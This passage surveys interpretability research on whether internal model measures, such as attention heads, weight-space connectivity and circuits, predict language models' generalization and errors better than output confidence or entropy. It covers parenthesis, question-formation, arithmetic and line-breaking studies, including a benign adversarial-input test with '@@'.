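| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For random held-out models, the training settings predicted the rule better than any internal measure of the network did, partly because the test included one-layer models, which never follow the nested rule. When all the test models had the same depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the internal measures still predicted the rule clearly better than chance.

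The general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to, don't measure nesting. They were summarized in 15 numbers per model, and they predicted which rule a model would follow slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so interpreting the heads makes the signal easier to understand but doesn't improve the prediction.

The comparison doesn't include a predictor based on the models' behavior. All the models had nearly perfect accuracy on familiar strings, but their output probabilities may have differed. For instance, a model that checks nesting might be more confident that a string is false when it has nesting violations as well as unequal counts. Anyone who suspects that a model counts can also test it on `())(` and a few similar strings. The internal measures are most useful when nobody has thought of such inputs.

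### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the *linear rule*) or the main clause's auxiliary verb (the *hierarchical rule*) to the front. In the training sentences, both rules always moved the same word.

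The hierarchical rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule turns it into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The models each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on unfamiliar ones varied.

Here the predictive head was one in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. That 76% made up 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule.

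By these figures, 45 of the 59 models with the head mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Overall, 53 of the 79 models (67%) did, so finding the head raises the probability only to 76%. Its absence is more informative because it lowers the probability to 40%. The head's ranking score on held-out models was 0.76.

Li and colleagues' name for the head, *Main Auxiliary-Detecting head*, also implies more than the definition shows. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would also meet the definition.

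*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for "doctor" could represent either the profession or the gender. Only inputs in which the two differ, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can show which one it represents.

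### Removing the heads

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in each parenthesis model attend equally to the preceding symbols, which removes any tracking of violations. They then grouped the models by how their heads had behaved on the unfamiliar strings.

In models with violation-detecting heads, the nesting score generally fell, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule. In models with sign-matching heads, the score rose. Sign-matching heads thus indicated that a model followed the nesting rule, but they made it follow the rule less well. The researchers found the same effects when they changed one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

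The reason may be that every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends more to the symbols that aren't violations than to those that show the string is badly nested.

The result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. When they grouped the models by the heads' behavior on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing the attention patterns tended to lower the nesting score for both types. Heads that change type may explain part of the difference, since 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on unfamiliar ones. So the heads that predict nesting from familiar data are not, as a group, harmful to it.

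Sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so they probably aren't leftovers like the first-symbol circuit. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either side effects of learning to nest or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Ablating the heads on familiar inputs therefore revealed little about what they did on unfamiliar ones. The correlation was low partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. A model that has lost its ability to check nesting can also stay accurate on familiar strings by counting alone, which gives the right answer for all of them.

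In the question-formation models, removing the predictive heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads still help predict which rule a model follows, but either other components perform the same function or the heads have no role in forming the question.

### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

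Li and colleagues argue that an internal pattern can help predict a model's behavior on unseen inputs without causing that behavior. They treat prediction as a separate goal from explanation, for which researchers often consider an intervention such as ablation the decisive test. They call their view instrumentalist because they judge a description of a model by whether its predictions come true. An earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented the parenthesis results as a challenge to the idea that only causal intervention can explain what a model does.

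In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ranking of evidence. An *association* shows that two things occur together. An *intervention* shows what happens, usually on average, when someone changes one of them. A *counterfactual* concerns a single case, such as what a model would have answered to a particular prompt if one activation had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

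They object to relying on associations mainly because those associations may not hold under new conditions. Probes, for instance, often fail when the inputs change. They argue that success on one test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would pass that test but fail elsewhere.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues claim an association between heads and rules across many models, which is what they measured. Joshi and colleagues treat ablation as evidence only of what happens under the conditions tested, not as proof of a mechanism. The correlation of 0.24 shows why that restriction matters.

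They do disagree about how useful a correlation is without an explanation. Without knowing why sign-matching heads accompany nesting, researchers can't say which change in architecture or training data would break the connection. Causal features may also be better predictors in some settings, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

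Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability findings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that the study of attention patterns meets none of these criteria. The held-out scores for the parenthesis models are evidence that it can be predictive, at least in small networks.

### Paths between copies of BERT

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained are another case in which internal differences match behavior, since their basins line up with their HANS scores. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, identified the basins by checking whether a path of low loss connects each pair of copies. For copies A and B with weights θ_A and θ_B, they built intermediate models with weights

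$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

for values of α between 0 and 1, and measured each one's loss on ordinary MNLI sentences. The height of the barrier between A and B is the largest value along the path of

$$L(\theta_\alpha) - \big[\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\big]$$

If both copies have a loss of 0.40 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.55, the barrier is at least 0.15. The researchers' own measure, the *convexity gap*, is the highest barrier on any part of the path, so it also detects a bump between two dips, even if the bump is no higher than the ends of the path.

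Grouping the copies by this measure produced two clusters, the smaller of which had 12 copies.

| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, where the lexical overlap heuristic fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

None of the 12 copies in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on these HANS items. The larger cluster averaged 30.1%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its copies also used the heuristic much of the time. They also tended to do worse on the HANS items that break the constituent heuristic, which treats any complete clause in the premise as true. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, including some crude rules about it, while the smaller one treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Models in both clusters therefore use shortcuts, but different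 ones.

The clusters could be useful early in training. In models trained to recognize paraphrases, copies near the center of a cluster moved closer to it as training continued, while some near the boundary switched from the weaker cluster to the better one. The measure also works with training loss alone, so it needs no separate test set.

Some simpler measures contain part of the same information. All 12 copies in the smaller cluster scored at least one standard deviation below the larger cluster's average on ordinary items, so ordinary accuracy was also a weak warning sign. The distance between two sets of weights was about as informative as the barriers, and Juneja and colleagues accept that distance may be what matters. Distance also takes much less computation, whereas measuring the paths between all pairs of 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time.

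### Whether the predictions carry over

A correlation found in one set of models may not hold in another. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues examined copies of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. These copies also did much better on the lexical overlap items.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) applies the correlational approach to larger image classifiers. It compares its measures to cholesterol levels, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. One measure, *effective dimension*, is the number of independent ways a model's activations vary among images of the same class, with more weight given to variation that matters for telling classes apart. Among models with similar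 accuracy on familiar classes, those with low effective dimension tended to do worse when the researchers reused the models' features to classify new kinds of objects.

They then tested published models that came in an older and a newer version. Effective dimension and a related measure picked the version that did better on new classes in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37% of the time. But the older version usually won, and the results imply that always choosing it would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%), only about six points less often than the internal measures. The measures' advantage over accuracy also did not extend to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar classes, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

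Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to large models, where individual heads are less likely to have separate roles. They also had two advantages that people studying a deployed model usually lack. First, they knew which rules the models might have learned, so they knew to look for heads that track violations. Second, they had many comparable models whose behavior on unfamiliar inputs they had already measured. Using general attention statistics reduces the need to know the rules, but the researchers still had to run 150 models on the unfamiliar strings before they could fit that predictor.

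## Predicting a language model's errors on changed inputs

Someone who relies on a single language model usually has no similar models to compare it with, and may want to know something narrower than which rule it follows, such as whether a particular answer is right. The model's output probabilities already give an indication of this with little computation. An internal measure is worth the extra work only if it predicts errors better than those probabilities do, especially on inputs unlike the ones researchers used to study the model.

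### Checking that the usual mechanism produced the answer

Huang and colleagues compared internal and behavioral predictors on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using five tasks. One task is *indirect object identification*. The model is given "Then, Maria and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" and must continue with Maria, the name that appears only once. Based on earlier research, they assume that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then outputs the name in that position.

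They test this with an *interchange intervention*, a type of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation thought to hold one variable. Take a second sentence, "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the bank. Anna decided to give a pen to", where the answer is Ben, the second name. If researchers insert the position from the sentence about Maria, the model should answer Anna instead. The new activation is

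$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

where r_base comes from the sentence about Anna, r_source comes from the sentence about Maria, and the rows of Q are the directions that encode the position. The researchers train Q on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly, so that the swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. For this task, the swap was most useful at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12.

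*Counterfactual simulation* uses the same swap to predict errors. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with "Maria", the first name. Researchers insert the position from that sentence into ten others that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the first name in nine of them, the score is 0.9 and "Maria" is probably right. If it does so in only five, something other than the position may have produced "Maria", so an error is more likely.

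This score can miss an error if the model computes the wrong position and then uses it to answer. If it computes "second" and answers "Tom", inserting that position into other sentences will produce their second names, and the score will be high. Researchers can avoid this by taking the expected position from the new sentence itself, which the method also allows. But anyone who can do that already knows the right answer, so on this task the method is more useful for studying how the model fails than for checking its answers.

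*Value probing* takes less computation. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions and use its probability for the most likely value as the score. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests that the model represents the position clearly, while 0.55 suggests that it doesn't. Value probing needs only examples of right answers for training, whereas an ordinary correctness probe also needs wrong ones.

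Huang and colleagues compared these methods by *AUC-ROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Li and colleagues also used AUC-ROC.

### Results on changed inputs

The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect how the model solves it. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows seven of the ten settings. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of the confidence measure, and the last column gives the better of two versions of counterfactual simulation.

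| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears once? | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? | Prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Which country is a city in? | Both example cities in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
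| Multiple-choice questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its clearest loss was on longer passages from Harry Potter, where confidence did better. Value probing was less reliable, reaching 0.777 with the new currency symbol but only 0.611 with Chinese names.

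Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes at the places where interchange interventions had located the variables, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of where it is applied. In all six settings where those places differed from the end of the prompt, the probes did better there than at the end. With Chinese names, the score rose from 0.607 to 0.806. This supports their main claim that information the model uses to produce its answer is a more robust guide than information that is merely present in its activations. The attention heads that predicted question formation are a contrasting case, because they did not contribute measurably to it.

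Simulation's win on prices depended on how the researchers read the output. The model answers these questions in free-form text. Simulation scored only 0.624 when it compared the first words of the output, but 0.856 when the researchers extracted the "yes" or "no". Extracting the answer did not help confidence, which scored 0.544 at best on the extracted words.

Huang and colleagues recommend confidence scores for tasks that mainly require recall, such as naming a city's country, and counterfactual simulation for tasks with a known procedure. Their results only partly support this advice. Simulation outperformed confidence scores by 0.03 with Japanese prompts and 0.04 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with more than 0.2 for prices and Chinese names. But it outperformed them by 0.19 when the example cities were in Suriname.

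A further experiment suggests that the size of the disruption matters too. The researchers put two example cities from the same country in the prompt and varied that country. With Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence's score dropped to 0.739 while simulation's stayed at 0.931.

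The success on cities also means that a high score doesn't imply a general algorithm. No rule gives a city's country, so the model has to look it up. Simulation tests whether that country controls the model's answer, which can be true of a lookup table as well as a general algorithm.

The AUC-ROC can make a predictor seem more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is typical of an AUC-ROC around 0.88. If a model is right 96% of the time, then among 1,000 answers the cutoff flags 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so six out of seven flags are false alarms.

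Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence, but not with the other two kinds of behavioral evidence, agreement between models and test items written to break a suspected shortcut. Such test items could show that Chinese names reduce accuracy from 98% to 83%, but not which of the model's answers are wrong. Simulation can help with individual answers, but it requires running the model many times for each one. The researchers did not use it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it took too much computation.

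*Inside-Out* applies the idea to images. It proposes circuit-based measures for choosing among vision transformers when the target images have no labels, and for monitoring a model after deployment. It argues that a model's confidence and its accuracy on familiar data are often unreliable predictors of its accuracy on changed images, because both use only the model's outputs.

### Sums in numerals and in words

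Language models that can work out 44 + 22 often can't work out forty-four plus twenty-two. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals and 36.4% in English words.

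The researchers wanted to know whether a model does better in words when it uses the same parts of the network as it does for numerals. They used *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching. Instead of replacing one activation at a time and rerunning the model, it estimates each unit's effect as

$$(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{changed}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

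where the a's are the unit's activations on the original problem and a changed one, and the derivative shows how fast the measured output m responds to that unit. The changed problem has the opposite sign, such as 44 − 22 in place of 44 + 22. The output m is how strongly the model favors the answer it gave to the original problem over the one it gave to the changed problem. Because both are the model's own answers, the method needs no answer key and works even when both are wrong.

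The numeral circuit consists of the 1% of MLP units with the largest average effects on problems in numerals. De Varda and colleagues used it to calculate two measures. *Circuit overlap* is the number of units shared by the numeral circuit and the top 1% of units for another format, divided by the number of units in at least one of the two circuits. If each circuit has 1,000 units and they share 253, the overlap is 253/1,747, or about 0.145. *Circuit loading* is the sum of the effects of all the units in the numeral circuit on a single problem.

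| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models with more overlap did better in English, but with only 13 models, the correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.92. Larger models may both understand number words better and share more units between formats, so some of the correlation could come from general ability.

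Loading provides more evidence because it varies from problem to problem within the same model. In English, correctly solved problems had significantly higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. The models were almost always wrong when loading was low, and although they were right more often when it was high, they still made many mistakes. Failure to use the circuit therefore predicts an error better than use of the circuit predicts a right answer. This is plausible because a model can use the right units and still make a mistake at another step. Errors are also easier to predict because they are so common in these formats. For the median model, predicting that every Italian answer was wrong would be correct about 93% of the time.

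The researchers compared loading with other predictors in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest was the *entropy* of the model's output as it begins its answer,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in whether answers were right, and entropy for 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. Loading did at least as well as two probes that the researchers had trained on labeled problems in numerals, and it added some information that the other predictors lacked. But entropy needs only the output probabilities, so anyone who could use just one of these measures should choose entropy.

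De Varda and colleagues also found that numerals have no special role. When they selected problems to balance accuracy across formats, a circuit found in any format could predict success in the others. Circuits found on numeral problems that the models got wrong did not predict success on problems written in words. The predictive signal seems to be activity that accompanies correct arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know what the circuit's units compute. A model could activate the circuit strongly whether it uses a bag of heuristics or a general algorithm.

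### Does a model use the same circuit for similar problems?

A general procedure for addition should work in much the same way for short and long numbers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this expectation into a measure. For each connection e between two components of a model M, he computes an importance

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\text{without } e}) - L(M)\big]$$

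where L measures performance and the average is over problems of one type. He then ranks the connections by importance for each type of problem and calculates the correlation between the rankings. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between pairs of types. If a model relies on the same connections for three-digit and seven-digit sums, the two rankings will be similar and stability will be high.

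Sun divided additions for Gemma 2 2B into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. Linking types at a correlation threshold of 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with a general procedure should do equally well on both, but Gemma did better when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20%.

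The number of clusters depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 types formed a single cluster, and at 1 every type was separate. The clusters match the accuracy gaps, but Sun did not use the clusters to predict the accuracy of models he had not tested. Swapping the two numbers in a set of sums would also have revealed the gap without circuit analysis.

A change of circuit is a warning only if the researcher already knows that the model should handle the two kinds of problem alike. In his second experiment, Sun gave the model phi-1.5 logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, parentheses don't change the answer, yet phi-1.5 used different circuits with them and its accuracy fell by 40%. It also used different circuits when the expressions included "and", but its accuracy hardly changed. Parentheses can change the answer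 in those expressions. For example, "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true.

In a third experiment, Sun found that asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write out their reasoning about sports statements improved their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. He measured stability between random subsets of the same questions, so the result shows that the circuits became more consistent, but it does not show that the models reused a procedure for simpler questions.

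Two circuits can also carry out the same algorithm with different components. Sun accepts this but argues that a model without such duplication is preferable, because duplicated mechanisms take longer to describe and give weaker guarantees of generalization. That is a reasonable basis for preferring one model to another, but a model with duplicated mechanisms can still have a general rule, so low stability is weak evidence that it lacks one.

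### Circuits that leave out the errors

Nikankin and colleagues left the model's mistakes out of their measurements, and a circuit can have high faithfulness without reproducing those mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the models they are supposed to explain.

Zhang and colleagues mainly tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the task of identifying the name that appears only once. The model's circuit for this task is one of the most closely studied. The model got only 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong. They took one circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and three found by automated methods, and fixed everything outside each circuit at average values. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4%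 to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

The researchers counted only the two names in the sentence as possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. The handmade circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the right answer in the other 84.8% of those cases. Because errors were so rare, it still agreed with the model nearly 99% of the time overall. It also scored high on a standard faithfulness measure, at 0.956.

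Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because the model's errors tend to be close. If the model scores the wrong name only slightly above the right one, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. On some other tasks, the gap shrank or disappeared. For example, on a set of science questions, one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. On the name task, however, all the circuits still did worse on errors.

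Automated methods might also find circuits that fail to reproduce the model's errors because so few of the examples they use are errors. When researchers gave errors half the total weight in one such method, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the science questions, a similar gap between agreement on correct answers and on errors remained for Gemma 2 2B, even though 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors.

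### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that the handmade circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, and added those that helped the circuit reproduce GPT-2's errors without changing many correct answers. They tested the resulting 63 additions on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 got wrong.

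| Version of the circuit | Agrees with the model's errors | Agrees with its correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade circuit | 14.22% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.11% | 98.93% |
| With a fixed preference for the repeated name | 20.44% | 98.93% |

The last row is a control. The wrong answer in this task is always the repeated name, so a circuit could reproduce more errors just by choosing that name more often. Choosing it more often helped far less than the selected additions did. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17.33% and 41.33% of the errors. The improvement on new prompts is strong evidence that the selected parts carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

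The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's errors but stopped matching GPT-2 on 106 prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly. The researchers traced some of the recovered errors to the object being given, which should not affect who receives it. GPT-2 has heads that steer it away from the repeated name, and some of the added heads pass them information about the object. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared when they held the output of the steering heads fixed.

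The original circuit could not have revealed this weakness because it omits the path from the object. A circuit found by identifying what the model needs to succeed may describe its usual procedure well but be of little help in predicting its mistakes. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem because it can flag answers that the usual mechanism seems not to have produced, though it doesn't explain what did produce them. To predict which inputs will cause errors, researchers also need to know what can interfere with that mechanism.

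### Using a mechanism to mislead a model

Anthropic researchers deliberately looked for such interference. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

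In the paper's main example, lines are up to 50 characters wide, and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would have 46 characters and the word would fit. On ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

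The researchers found that several attention heads in the first layers estimate the length of the current line. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, then adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. The heads cover different ranges, and together they produce a fairly accurate count. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Later components compare the remaining room with the length of the word the model is about to write.

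To confirm that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of it with the average for other line lengths, which changed where the model broke the line. The mechanism looks like a general procedure built from approximate parts. It works across many line widths without a separate table for each, but it depends on attention heads attending to the right starting point for the count.

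The researchers looked for other situations in which those heads are active. The heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they sometimes attend to "@@", which separates information about the change from the code itself. It can make sense to start counting there. The researchers guessed that "@@" might also disrupt the heads in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break. As they had expected, the heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break.

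They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most sequences lowered it moderately and left a line break as the most likely next token. A few, including "@@" and several others common in code, lowered it much more. Sequences that disrupted the attention of the counting heads more also tended to change the prediction more. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

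This was a prediction about an unfamiliar input, and it could have failed. Someone who only tested outputs could also have found "@@" and the other disruptive sequences by trying the same 180. But they would first have needed a reason to insert pairs of symbols into ordinary prose, and knowing the mechanism provided one. The experiment doesn't show how often such inputs occur by accident or how many other weaknesses the model's line counting has.

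### The case for interpretation as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al.) argues that this kind of work should become part of model evaluation, because tests can show that a model fails but not why.

The paper connects each of its three standards with a way interpretation could help. Interpretation could guide repairs to a known fault if its claims about the cause are falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong. It could detect a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer if the finding is reproducible and still holds when the inputs change. If it makes specific predictions about new inputs, it could also warn of failures that nobody has observed, and researchers could use those predictions to write harder tests.

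A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts chosen by experts and then bases its answer on them. When medical experts corrected those concepts in a model that reads knee X-rays, its predictions improved significantly. Sparse autoencoders are less dependable. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. So an intervention that uses such a feature might work in testing but fail when the model is deployed on different text.

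| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

They judge that none of the four types of method meets all three standards. The ratings are broad judgments about whole families of methods, and some seem too harsh. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used attention patterns, along with causal experiments, to make a falsifiable prediction about "@@" that proved correct. The rating for probes may be too generous, since the correctness probes that Huang and colleagues studied often became much less accurate when the prompts changed.

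The standards also do not include a comparison with methods that need less computation. A measure can be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive and still be less informative than the model's output probabilities. For example, circuit loading was much less informative than entropy for Spanish sums.
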